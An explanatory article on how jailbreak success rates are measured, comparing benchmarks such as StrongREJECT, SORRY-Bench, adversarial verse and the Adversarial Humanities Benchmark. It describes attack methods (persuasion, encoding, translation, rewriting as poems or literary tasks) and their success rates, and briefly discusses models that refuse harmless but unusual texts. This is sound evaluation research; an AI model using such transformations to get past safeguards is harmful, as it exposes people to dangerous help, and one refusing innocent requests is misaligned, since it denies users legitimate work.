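When Souly and colleagues published the StrongREJECT benchmark in 2024, they wrote that it was "perhaps more common than not" for developers of jailbreaks to exaggerate their effectiveness substantially. Many papers were reporting success rates close to 100%. Souly and colleagues mainly blamed the lack of a good standard benchmark, which left researchers to choose their own prompts and scoring methods. This charge is broader than cherry-picking, because a team that reported every result honestly could still exaggerate if it counted useless responses as successes.

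Souly and colleagues built the 313 StrongREJECT prompts to avoid the faults they had found in other sets. In AdvBench, for instance, 24 of the 520 prompts asked for bomb-making instructions. Other sets included questions that no model could answer, such as a request for a diagnosis that didn't describe the symptoms. The StrongREJECT prompts cover six categories that the major developers all prohibit, with at least 50 prompts in each. Souly and colleagues produced 221 of them and took the rest from earlier sources, after removing near-duplicates and vague requests. They also required that someone with internet access could write a good answer within an hour, so that judges could check the facts and researchers could publish responses without revealing anything dangerous.

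They also excluded existing prompts that any of nine models readily answered. This makes sense in a test of attacks, because an attack should not be credited with a response the model would have given anyway. But because they selected requests that models refuse, the set cannot show how often models refuse harmful requests in general. And if some of those refusals depended on chance, models would answer a few of the prompts on a second try even without an attack.

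Souly and colleagues' scoring rule gives a refusal zero and rates other responses for how specific and convincing they are. To check it, they paid five people to rate responses and compared 1,361 of their scores with those of automated judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge model following the StrongREJECT instructions scored responses an average of 0.01 higher than the human raters did, while a search for refusal phrases scored them 0.48 higher.

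"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" tested 37 jailbreak methods with all 313 of its prompts on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, which were all released in 2024 or earlier. Most methods did much worse than the papers introducing them had reported. On GPT-4o, the best method scored an average of 0.74, and only one other averaged above 0.5.

This is good evidence that the published figures did not carry over to a stricter test, but it doesn't show how much each team exaggerated. A StrongREJECT score measures the quality of responses as well as their number. An attack that got a half-useful answer to every request would score about 0.5, but its ASR under a lenient rule would be 100%. Some of the models were also newer than those in the original papers, and Souly and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained them against one of the published attacks.

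As another explanation for the gap, Souly and colleagues proposed that jailbreaks tend to make a model's answers worse. They tested this by sending the altered prompts to Dolphin, a model without safety training. Dolphin would answer harmful requests anyway, so differences in its scores had to come from the quality of its answers. They also gave GPT-4o 171 harmless multiple-choice questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusal tended to reduce answer quality the most. A researcher who counted only refusals would have ranked these jailbreaks among the most successful.

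### What later studies confirmed and changed

*GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap between published and retested figures. It reviewed 37 jailbreak papers and found that keyword search was both the most common way to judge success and the most error-prone. For each of 200 harmful questions, it provided a checklist of the things and steps a useful answer would have to contain. It tested ten methods on five models from 2023 and 2024. Some of the methods had published success rates above 90%, but the best reached only about 30% in this test.

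But the two percentages measure different things. Huang and colleagues' figure is the average share of checklist items that the responses contained, so a response with half of the items counts as half a success. They also left out models with weak refusals. One of these failed to refuse about 40% of AdvBench even without an attack, and including such models would probably have raised the average.

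They also criticised StrongREJECT, arguing that a judge without specific criteria for each question tends to give extreme scores and so works little better than a yes-or-no test. *JailMeter* (2026) objects that the material jailbreaks add to a response can distort the StrongREJECT score. Both criticisms concern the accuracy of the scoring, and neither supports the older practice of counting every non-refusal as a success.

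The claim that jailbreaks make answers worse has changed more. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, tested it with questions that have a known correct answer. They made models refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions, used jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and measured how much accuracy the models had lost:

$$\text{jailbreak tax}=\frac{\text{original accuracy}-\text{accuracy after jailbreak}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

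If a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly and only 40% after a jailbreak, the jailbreak tax (the relative drop in accuracy) is 50%. Such losses are common, and for some attacks on models from 2024 the tax was as high as 92%. For others it was close to zero, even though they overcame refusal about as often.

Jailbreaks also reduce accuracy less in more capable models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of 28 jailbreaks on several of Anthropic's models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.6 with the most reasoning lost only 7.7%. These figures use the best of ten ways of asking for each jailbreak, so they describe what a persistent attacker could get, and multiple-choice questions are easier to answer than many real requests.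 The result still weakens one of Souly and colleagues' reasons for doubting high success rates, because a strong model's answer to a harmful request is more likely to be useful today than in 2024. It doesn't show whether researchers who report high success rates cherry-picked their prompts.

### When it is fair to pick the best prompts

Attackers select their prompts too. Someone who wants help with a crime will try prompts that have worked for other people and drop those that haven't, so a test of the best available prompts can be more realistic than a test of average ones. When Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreak methods, most did poorly, but the average score on GPT-4o was 0.95 when they took the best method for each request. They concluded that the models remained highly vulnerable. Their results support both the charge that most jailbreaks were overrated and the argument that an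 attacker needs only one that works.

A second defence is that skilled writers find failures that automated methods miss. In Wei and colleagues' tests on GPT-4, the best hand-designed attack succeeded on 94% of the 32 requests, while two attacks in which a language model helped disguise the request reached 34% and 22%. By 2024 the advantage was less clear, since the most effective methods in Souly and colleagues' tests used one model to rewrite prompts for another. But experts were still valuable in 2026, when Zhu and colleagues took most of their jailbreaks from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards, including people who had submitted jailbreaks to Anthropic for a reward. A standard list of automated attacks would have left these jailbreaks out.

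The critics mostly accept that examples are useful. Nguyen and colleagues write that a successful example demonstrates a vulnerability, and Chouldechova and colleagues call such work an existence proof. The critics object to conclusions about how often such vulnerabilities occur, or which model is safer, when the prompts or procedures cannot support them.

Researchers are cherry-picking when they choose prompts because they worked and then present the success rate as typical of a wider group, or when they leave out failed attempts that a reader would need to interpret the rate. For example, a team that tried 300 prompts and found 20 that worked can present only those 20 without misleading anyone, as long as it discloses how it selected them. It would be cherry-picking if it reported a 100% success rate on the 20 and didn't mention the other 280.

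### How researchers can limit selection

One way to reduce cherry-picking is to decide how to choose the prompts before seeing the attack's results. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) does this, using numerical criteria and then human review to select 264 prompts from the AILuminate practice set, 24 for each of 11 hazard categories. The equal numbers prevent anyone from filling the test with topics on which an attack works well. MLCommons sends each prompt to the models both as written and in transformed versions. But the reviewers favour short, direct prompts that are easy to transform, and they look for prompts where there is safe behaviour for an attack to overcome, so the results may not apply to longer or more ambiguous requests. Readers can see this bias because the selection rule is published.

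Another remedy is to develop an attack on one set of prompts and test it on another. Wei and colleagues compared attacks using their 32 requests, which came from the developers' safety testing. They then tested the three best attacks on 317 new requests, which they did not look at until they had finished collecting the data. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Attack | GPT-4, first 32 | GPT-4, new 317 | Claude v1.3, first 32 | Claude v1.3, new 317 |
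|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best combined attack | 94% | 93% | 81% | 87% |
| Second combined attack | 69% | 86% | 84% | 89% |
| Role-play prompt | 75% | 86% | 0% | 0% |

If the attacks had succeeded on the first set by luck, their success rates should have fallen on the second. Only one fell, by one percentage point, and four rose. The new requests may have been easier, because GPT-4 generated them, whereas the first set resembled examples that the developers had used in safety training. Wei and colleagues also kept only new requests that both models refused when asked directly. The test is still strong evidence that the attacks did not depend on the particular requests in the first set. It cannot show whether they would work on other models, and there is reason for caution because the role-play prompt failed completely on Claude.

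In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) followed 20 hand-written poems with 1,200 benchmark prompts automatically converted to verse, partly "to avoid selection bias".

Researchers can also report everything they tried. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that many attacks have adjustable settings and that papers often give the result for only one. Readers then can't tell whether that setting was typical or the best of many. The omission can also make a model look safer than it is, because different settings may succeed on different requests. Across two families of attack and three models, the attack success rate of the best single setting was 18 to 33 percentage points below the union rate, which is the share of base prompts for which at least one setting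 succeeded. Reporting every setting takes little extra work, since the researchers have already run the tests. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend comparing attacks using the same number of responses for each.

Outsiders can't check the results if the prompts are secret. Bisconti and colleagues withheld their poems for safety reasons, so other researchers can't repeat the test or judge whether the poems still make the same requests. The security expert Bruce Schneier disagreed with the decision and wrote in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry* (2025) that they should release their data.

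However, researchers have real reasons to keep some prompts secret. Wei and colleagues left out the exact prompts for their strongest attacks and told OpenAI and Anthropic about their results before publication. Souly and colleagues explain that publishing a jailbreak is riskier than publishing a single harmful response, because people can reuse the jailbreak for other requests. MLCommons also keeps its attack prompts private, in line with its policy on the official AILuminate prompts.

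Controlled access would address much of Schneier's objection. Researchers could publish their selection rule and full results, and let a few outside experts examine the prompts under an agreement not to share them. To check for cherry-picking, those experts would also need the discarded prompts and a record of every attempt. If they saw only the prompts that produced failures, they could confirm that the failures are real but couldn't tell how often they occur.

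## How much does refusal fall when a whole benchmark is transformed?

Researchers who transform every prompt in a fixed benchmark can't keep only the ones that drew harmful responses. They also give the same models the original prompts, which provides a baseline. Such tests have found harmful responses to between 0% and 97% of requests, depending on the model and the transformation. An average over several transformations therefore means little unless readers know which ones it includes.

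### Twenty transformations of the same requests

Xie and colleagues published SORRY-Bench in 2024 and presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. Every model they tested dates from 2024 or earlier, so their percentages are out of date, but the benchmark is still useful because it compares 20 transformations side by side. These are six changes of writing style, five persuasion techniques, four encodings and five translations. They wrote all 440 base prompts as direct instructions to give every transformation the same starting point.

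They sent the base prompts to 56 models but only had enough computing power to test the transformed versions on eight. The table shows how often each of the eight complied with the base prompts and the average change in percentage points for each family. The last column covers three of the five languages.

| Model (2024 or earlier) | Base prompts | Style | Persuasion | Encoding | Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi |
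|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | +10 | +60 | −6 | −1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | +5 | +52 | −15 | +21 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | +4 | +31 | −21 | +33 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | +6 | +36 | −34 | +27 |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | +3 | +60 | −18 | +57 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | +3 | +36 | −33 | −23 |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | +4 | +16 | −67 | −45 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | +6 | +14 | −68 | −39 |

Persuasion lowered refusal the most. It raised compliance in 39 of the 40 combinations of model and technique, by as much as 67 points. But persuasion adds reasons for answering, so the transformed request is not quite the same as the original. Some of the rise may also come from judge error. Xie and colleagues noticed that a response to a persuasive prompt can contain a list that looks helpful but doesn't do what the user asked.

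Style changes had smaller and more mixed effects. Technical vocabulary raised compliance by 8 to 19 points for all eight models, while phrasing the request as a question slightly lowered it for six of them. Role play raised compliance by 30 points for Mistral 7B and lowered it by 4 for Llama 3 8B.

Most of the models couldn't read the encoded requests. Xie and colleagues had only two labels and counted the resulting nonsense as refusal, which made the models appear safer. Mistral 7B complied with two thirds of the plain requests and almost none of the encoded ones, but encoding is unlikely to have made it more cautious. GPT-4o, which was better at following complex instructions, could evidently read two of the four encodings. Its compliance rose by 12 and 16 points on those two and fell by 20 and 30 points on the others.

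Translation had a similar effect. Vicuna, Mistral and OpenChat were poor at the three less common languages and complied less often in them. GPT-3.5, Gemma and both Llama models were better at these languages, and their compliance rose by 20 to 60 points. GPT-4o stayed within 4 points of its English rate in every language. In Chinese and French, which the weaker models could also handle, compliance rose by 2 to 15 points for seven of the eight models.

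An average over all 20 transformations would hide these differences. GPT-4o's compliance would rise from 30% to 47%, while Mistral 7B's would fall from 67% to 53%, making Mistral 7B look safer on transformed prompts. But with the persuasive prompts alone, Mistral 7B complied 83% of the time.

The starting points also matter. Mistral 7B could gain at most 33 points because it already complied with 67% of the base prompts. One way to allow for this is to divide the rise by the share of requests that had not produced a harmful response before:

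$$\text{relative loss}=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{transformed}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{base}}}{1-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{base}}}$$

By this measure, persuasion reduced refusals by about 85% for GPT-4o and 50% for Mistral 7B. These are net figures, since some requests may have changed from compliance to refusal.

### Verse written by hand and by machine

In November 2025, Icaro Lab published the study that tested models with 20 hand-written poems and then with 1,200 benchmark prompts converted to verse. The lab belongs to DEXAI, a company that offers AI ethics services and could benefit from evidence that models are unsafe.

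In the first stage, the researchers sent the 20 poems, in English and Italian, to 25 models from nine developers. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 62%, ranging from 0% for GPT-5 nano to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the second stage, they had a language model turn the 1,200 public AILuminate prompts into verse, using one standard instruction. The average ASR rose from 8.08% for the prose prompts to 43.07% for the verse versions, so the share of safe responses fell from 91.92% to 56.93%, a relative drop of 38%.

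The study's summary reports success rates up to 18 times higher in verse. That matches the result for a single model, Qwen3-Max, whose rate rose from 2.9% to 55.4%. The average rate rose about fivefold. When the baseline is low, a few more harmful responses to the prose prompts would reduce ratios like these considerably. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave slightly fewer harmful responses to verse prompts (0.6%) than to prose prompts (2.3%).

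### Does the second stage answer doubts about the first?

The first stage used only twenty poems, and the people who wrote them also chose which to use. The researchers presented the second stage partly as a response to this problem. In it, they automatically converted all 1,200 requests from a set chosen by an outside organisation. If the first result had come only from choosing easy requests or polishing each poem, it should have disappeared in the second stage.

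This is good evidence against the suspicion about easy requests. The ASR rose by 25 to 45 percentage points in all 12 hazard categories, which neither chance nor leniency on a few topics could explain. But the second stage doesn't confirm the 62% figure, and it is less independent of the first stage than it seems.

The two stages cover different topics. By the researchers' count, eight of the 20 poems concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, six concern cyberattacks, three concern manipulation, and three concern the loss of human control over an AI system. A twelfth of AILuminate's prompts concern weapons of mass destruction, and it has no category for loss of control.

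The mix of topics could account for much of the gap between 62% for the handwritten poems and 43% for the converted prompts, so the gap can't be attributed to writing by hand alone. The seven poems listed under weapons had an average ASR of about 50%, compared with 45% for the converted prompts in the nearest AILuminate category. The six poems on cyberattacks averaged 78%, which raised the overall average for the handwritten poems. There are too few poems in each category for firm conclusions.

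The model that converted the prompts in the automatic stage was given some of the hand-written poems as examples of style, so whatever made those poems effective could have carried over to all 1,200 prompts. The researchers also label the hand-written set the "Top 20" in their results, which suggests that they chose it from a larger number of poems. If they chose this kind of poem because it worked, the automatic stage removed selection among requests but not among transformations.

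The weakness would still be real, but the 43% would apply only to one kind of verse written by one model. The researchers acknowledge that they used a single instruction and converting model, and that other ways of producing verse might give different figures. A more independent test would use several converting models and give them no examples that had already succeeded.

Outsiders can't easily check how similar the two sets are, because the researchers withheld the prompts and printed only a harmless stand-in about baking. In *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, Bruce Schneier criticised the decision to withhold them.

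### What else changes when a prompt becomes a poem?

*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same lab, examined the effect in more detail on one small model, Qwen3-14B. It used 1,197 AILuminate prompts in prose and 1,200 in verse. The ASR rose from 10.44% for prose to 46.92% for verse, close to the average rise in the first study.

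They also tested 20 matched pairs of prose and verse requests and labelled the responses by hand. The model gave harmful responses to seven of the poems (35%) and six of the prose versions (30%). Twenty pairs are too few to show that verse had no effect, but the result illustrates why a hand-crafted set needs its own baseline. Without the prose versions, a reader might have attributed the whole 35% to verse. The 8% baseline in the 2025 study was measured on the AILuminate prompts, so it can't serve as a baseline for the 20 hand-written poems.

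Converting the prompts to verse changed several things at once, including their length, which grew to an average of 3.3 times that of the prose versions. To find out which features mattered, Sorokoletova and colleagues took 30 pairs of prompts and added or removed one poetic device at a time. A single change altered the outcome in about 16% of cases. Adding rhyme to the prose prompts, for example, turned seven refusals into harmful responses. But the researchers attributed all seven changes to vocabulary, because making the lines rhyme had meant replacing words that tend to trigger refusal.

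This fits Golchin and Wetter's finding that standard base prompts are full of overt cues. Part of the apparent effect of verse may come from losing those cues, which could also happen in plain prose. Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from unusual style and changed vocabulary together, not from any single device.

The instruction to the converting model also affected both the style of the new version and what it asked for, so some poems may have requested more than their base prompts did. A rise in the ASR would then partly reflect more harmful requests. Human reviewers could check this by comparing each poem with its base prompt before any model answered it.

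### Five more styles and 31 models

Galisai, Cifani and colleagues extended the lab's work in April 2026 with *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*. They again started with AILuminate prompts and had DeepSeek V3.2 rewrite them in five styles borrowed from literature and scholarship. The benchmark has 7,047 items, and they tested 31 models. The attack success rate (ASR) was 3.84% for the original prompts and about 55% for the transformed prompts overall, ranging from about 37% for the least effective style to about 65% for the most effective. The share of attacks that failed therefore fell by 54%.

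The paper gives slightly different numbers in different places. The abstract has 65.0% for the most effective style and 55.75% overall, while the results section has 64.68% and 55.14%. The gap between original and transformed prompts is given as both 51.9 and 51.3 points. These differences probably come from two ways of averaging. The simple mean of the 31 models' rates is 55.75%, whereas pooling all the responses would give less weight to models with fewer usable responses. The list of tested models also includes GPT-5.4 nano, which has no results, and omits MiniMax M2.7, which has results. These inconsistencies don't affect the main finding.

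The percentages published for each hazard category are mostly multiples of about 1/45, which suggests that a typical model answered around 45 transformed prompts in each of 15 categories. The total is nearly 700 prompts per model, or about a tenth of the benchmark. If the prompts were independent, the margin of error for a rate near 50% would be about 4 points for a model overall and 15 points for a single category. The true margins are wider because prompts that share a base request or a style are not fully independent.

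### Results by provider

The next table groups the 31 models by provider. The mean gives each model equal weight, so it can differ slightly from the figures in the paper.

| Provider | Models | Lowest and highest ASR | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 9.2–25.5% | 16.8% |
| MiniMax | 1 | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI | 4 | 22.5–59.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen | 5 | 29.3–63.8% | 42.0% |
| Meta | 2 | 61.5–63.6% | 62.6% |
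| xAI | 2 | 54.2–77.2% | 65.7% |
| ByteDance | 3 | 62.5–72.0% | 67.0% |
| Mistral AI | 2 | 65.2–79.8% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 72.6–74.5% | 73.6% |
| Z.ai | 2 | 72.3–75.3% | 73.8% |
| Moonshot AI | 1 | 74.1% | 74.1% |
| Google | 4 | 68.4–81.0% | 75.0% |

Transforming the prompts raised the attack success rate (ASR), the share of prompts that drew a harmful response, by about 14 percentage points even for Anthropic, the most resistant provider. For Moonshot AI, it rose by 72.5 points. Nearly all the models had done well on the original prompts, so those results gave little indication of how much the providers would differ.

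A provider's average depends heavily on which of its models the researchers included. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini had ASRs of 30.2% and 22.5%, but OpenAI's two older downloadable models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, had 55.6% and 59.5%. Without those two, OpenAI's average would fall from 42% to about 26%. MiniMax and Moonshot AI had only one model each, so their averages are just that model's ASR.

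The 2025 verse study and the new benchmark tested five of the same models. Both used AILuminate prompts and panels of three language models as judges, so their results are roughly comparable.

| Model | Prose, 2025 study | Verse, 2025 study | Five styles, 2026 benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 25.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.8% | 8.9% | 55.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.9% | 23.3% | 59.5% |
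| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.1% | 43.4% | 63.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.5% | 49.6% | 61.5% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had seemed immune to prompts rewritten as verse, but it gave harmful responses to a quarter of the prompts in the five new styles. gpt-oss-120b gave harmful responses six times as often in the new styles as in verse. Resistance to one change of style appears to be poor evidence of resistance to others, although the two projects used different selections of prompts and somewhat different procedures.

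Galisai and colleagues also sort their results by three kinds of risk named in a European Union code of practice. Weapons of mass destruction had the highest ASR, at 57.5%, followed by "cyber offence" at 56.5% and "harmful manipulation" at 54.7%. The last two names are misleading. The cyber group consists of AILuminate's categories for intellectual property and privacy, so its 56.5% does not measure how often hacking requests succeed. The manipulation group contains nearly everything else, including violent crime and self-harm.

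The average for weapons also combines very different results from individual models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave no harmful responses in this category, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2512 gave harmful responses to about 91% of the prompts. With around 45 prompts, a score of zero is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

### Is the change really one of style?

Galisai and colleagues interpret the gap as a lack of "stylistic robustness", but each item in their benchmark also asks the model to perform an analytical task on the rewritten text, and doing the task is supposed to produce the harmful content. They added the task to create a conflict between completing an assignment and refusing it. That conflict matches the first explanation Wei and colleagues gave for failures of safety training, a clash between being helpful and being safe, whereas unfamiliar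 style matches the second.

One of the five styles comes from an earlier project by the same lab. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) says that these prompts change the style, as the poems do, and also add a fictional frame and a structured task. It concludes that Wei and colleagues' two mechanisms probably operate together.

The rise of about 52 points therefore measures the combined effect of changing the style and the task. The published results don't show whether it came mainly from the style, the task, or the combination. This makes little difference to a developer who wants to know whether the transformation works, but it bears on the claim that models fail because they don't recognise harm in an unfamiliar style. The same analytical task in ordinary prose might have produced much of the rise. Tests that vary the style and the task separately could settle this.

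### One model as rewriter, judge and subject

DeepSeek V3.2 rewrote the prompts, was one of the three judges and was also one of the 31 models tested. As the rewriter, it might have produced text that was particularly easy for it to interpret. As a judge, it might have scored its own responses more leniently or more severely than those of other models. Its ASR of 74.5% was among the higher ones but close to those of several unrelated models, so there is no obvious sign that its other roles affected its result. The other two judges, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, were also tested.

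Three judges set each label by majority vote, so DeepSeek V3.2 could not decide a case alone. Human reviewers saw only responses that lacked a majority or that the process flagged as uncertain. Few responses would have lacked a majority, because three judges choosing between two labels always produce one if all of them answer.

The instructions to the judges may matter more than who the judges were. Each judge had to label a response unsafe when in doubt and saw it without the original request, so the judge couldn't check whether the response provided what the base prompt asked for. The same rules produced an ASR of only 3.84% on the original prompts, so they can't by themselves explain the high figures. But an essay-like analysis of an obscure text is harder to classify than a plain refusal, so the rule about doubtful cases would have affected the transformed prompts more.

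The benchmark also does not measure refusal directly, because the label "safe" includes harmless responses from a model that misunderstood the task.

### Missing harmless prompts

Galisai and colleagues discuss earlier benchmarks that combine harmful and harmless requests, but they report no harmless prompts of their own, so their results can't provide a harm gap for the transformed versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest ASR, at 9.2%. It may have detected the harmful requests behind the unusual writing, or it may have refused many strange texts regardless of their content. A model that refused strange texts in general would score well on this benchmark, but it might also refuse to help a student with a difficult but innocent passage. SORRY-Bench has the same limitation, because all its base prompts are potentially unsafe.

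Some newer tests score both how often models refuse harmful requests and how often they answer harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that combines the two, using harmless requests about the same types of harm. Refusals of harmful requests carry more weight, but a model can't get the top score by refusing everything. One of the index's five tests checks whether models still refuse harmful requests when common adversarial techniques are used. The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark could also score both by adding harmless requests rewritten in its five styles, with the same analytical tasks attached.

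The index also starts with harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out topics on which the right response is a matter of judgment. Galisai and colleagues include such topics, and their highest ASR for any hazard, 69%, was for advice about elections, where one developer may accept a response that another forbids.

The models in the April 2026 benchmark are no longer the newest. Gray Swan, a security startup, keeps a public record of safety tests called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes models released in November 2026. Single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, Google's three models from the Gemini 3 generation gave harmful responses to between 61% and 89% of the weapons prompts.

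Gray Swan uses its own private prompts, including attacks that take several turns of conversation, so the contrast does not measure progress. A direct comparison would require running the same transformed prompts on both generations of models.

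## Does ordinary rewording change the result?

People make the same request in different words, as a question or an instruction, and in different languages, but few phrase it as a poem or a literary exercise. If the ordinary differences affect whether a model refuses, a fixed benchmark's result depends partly on how its makers happened to word the prompts. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the intent of each request fixed and changing only its form.

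### The same 370 requests in five forms

Zhou and colleagues took 370 base prompts from HarmBench and AdvBench after removing duplicates. Of these, 100 concern physical harm, 100 cyber abuse, 100 fraud and 70 violent crime. They then prepared four more versions of each prompt: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question.

Some earlier studies told the tested model to transform the prompts itself, which made it hard to separate the model's skill at rewriting from its willingness to help. Zhou and colleagues prepared every prompt in advance and sent the same text to every model. They used machine translation for three of the four new forms because it never refuses, while language models asked to rewrite harmful text often refuse or distort it. The paraphrases, for example, are prompts translated into a distant language and back. A language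 model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the fourth form, indirect questions.

Five models answered each of the 1,850 prompts once, at a temperature of zero (minimum randomness) and with a limit of 256 tokens per response. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the responses and agreed closely with a human annotator on a sample of them. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for each form. Both GPT models and DeepSeek-V3 date from 2024.

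| Form | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard wording | 18.9% | 14.9% | 15.1% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 12.4% |
| Paraphrase | 13.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% | 7.0% | 7.3% | 11.1% |
| Chinese | 20.0% | 7.8% | 15.1% | 6.2% | 13.5% | 12.5% |
| English and Chinese | 19.2% | 6.5% | 15.1% | 4.3% | 7.3% | 10.5% |
| Indirect question | 6.8% | 7.3% | 10.8% | 6.2% | 8.4% | 7.9% |

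Rewording barely changed the average, and the standard wording was nearly the most dangerous of the five. The low figure for indirect questions is partly misleading, because some of them had become abstract and lost most of their harm. The judge found the original intent in 82.4% of the indirect questions, compared with 92 to 94% of the other reworded forms.

A lower ASR did not always mean more refusal. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave about half as many harmful responses in Chinese as in English, yet its refusal rate also fell, from 71.4% to 58.6%. If no response counted as both harmful and a refusal, the share that was neither rose from about 14% to about 34%. The limit on response length may have contributed by cutting off some responses before the harmful part.

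### Counting the prompts that changed

An average can stay the same while individual prompts change in opposite directions. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared each new form with the standard wording prompt by prompt. This is the comparison for GPT-4o mini and the Chinese translation, with the unchanged prompts worked out from the published rates:

| | Safe in Chinese | Harmful in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
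| **Safe in English** | 318 | 24 |
| **Harmful in English** | 2 | 26 |

They analysed such tables with a method that the statistician Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) explain in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that the method suits language models because both sets of responses come from the same prompts and so are not independent samples. Only the prompts whose outcome changed can show whether one rate is higher than the other, so the test excludes the 344 prompts here that had the same outcome in both languages.

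That leaves 26 prompts. If translation made harmful responses neither more nor less likely overall, each of the 26 would be as likely to have changed in one direction as in the other, like the toss of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 2 is then

$$p=2\times\frac{\binom{26}{0}+\binom{26}{1}+\binom{26}{2}}{2^{26}}=\frac{704}{67{,}108{,}864}\approx 0.00001$$

With five models and four new forms, there were 20 such tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about one would look significant by chance, so Zhou and colleagues applied a stricter threshold. Six results met it. Five were reductions in harmful responses, and the sixth was an increase, for GPT-4o mini in Chinese. That increase would not have met the stricter threshold without the pairing, because treating the English and Chinese responses as separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.008.

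Rewording may also have had an effect that the 14 other tests missed. In a typical test, the result changed for only 26 of the 370 prompts, and with so few changes the method reliably detects only splits at least as uneven as about 20 to 6. McNemar's test also measures only the net change. If 13 responses had changed from safe to harmful and 13 from harmful to safe, it would have shown no difference, even though the model had treated 26 requests inconsistently.

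### The union rate

The union rate captures such changes because it counts a base prompt if at least one of its forms gets a harmful response. Suppose two models each receive ten base prompts, each in three forms. The table, which uses invented data, lists the base prompts that get a harmful response.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard wording | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Paraphrase | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
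| Translation | 1, 2 | 5, 6 |
| ASR in every form | 20% | 20% |
| Union rate | 20% | 60% |

A fixed benchmark would rate the two models as equally safe, and so would an average over the three forms. But someone who can try all three forms will get a harmful response to six requests from Model B and only two from Model A. In symbols, if $H_{ij}$ is 1 when form $j$ of prompt $i$ gets a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the union rate for $n$ prompts is

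$$U=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j H_{ij}$$

It is never lower than the ASR of the worst single form and never higher than the ASRs of all the forms added together.

Model B also has an advantage, since none of its failures occurs in every form. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, studied this trade-off in ordinary ability tests, where the aim is a correct answer. They compared 118 pairs of models whose average scores across several wordings were nearly equal. In 53% of the pairs, the model that was better at getting at least one of five wordings right was worse at getting all five right. For harmful requests, the union rate is usually more relevant because an attacker needs only one wording that works.

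Zhou and colleagues found the following union rates. The last column gives the share of all 370 prompts that were safe in the standard wording but harmful in another form.

| Model | Standard wording | Worst single form | Union rate | Safe only until reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 5.4% |
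| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 6.2% |

The union rate exceeded the worst single form by 3.3 to 12.9 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest case. None of the new forms raised its ASR, and three cut it by close to half, yet together they exposed 48 more harmful responses than the standard wording. Counting only the versions that kept their intent lowered its union rate slightly, from 27.8% to 25.9%.

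### Is the larger union an artefact?

Adding another form can't lower a union rate. Even asking five times with a single wording would raise it if the responses were partly random. Zhou and colleagues report that the confidence intervals for the gap between the union and the worst single form exclude zero for all five models, but this is an easy test to pass because the gap can't be negative.

Their best reply is a repeat test, in which they sent the standard wording of all 370 prompts five times to GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3. The judge's label never changed, although the responses varied in wording, including 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeats. With no changes across 370 prompts, the true rate of label changes is unlikely to be above about 1%. The new forms had exposed 9.2% of prompts for GPT-4o mini and 6.2% for DeepSeek-V3, so chance can explain little of the increase for these two models.

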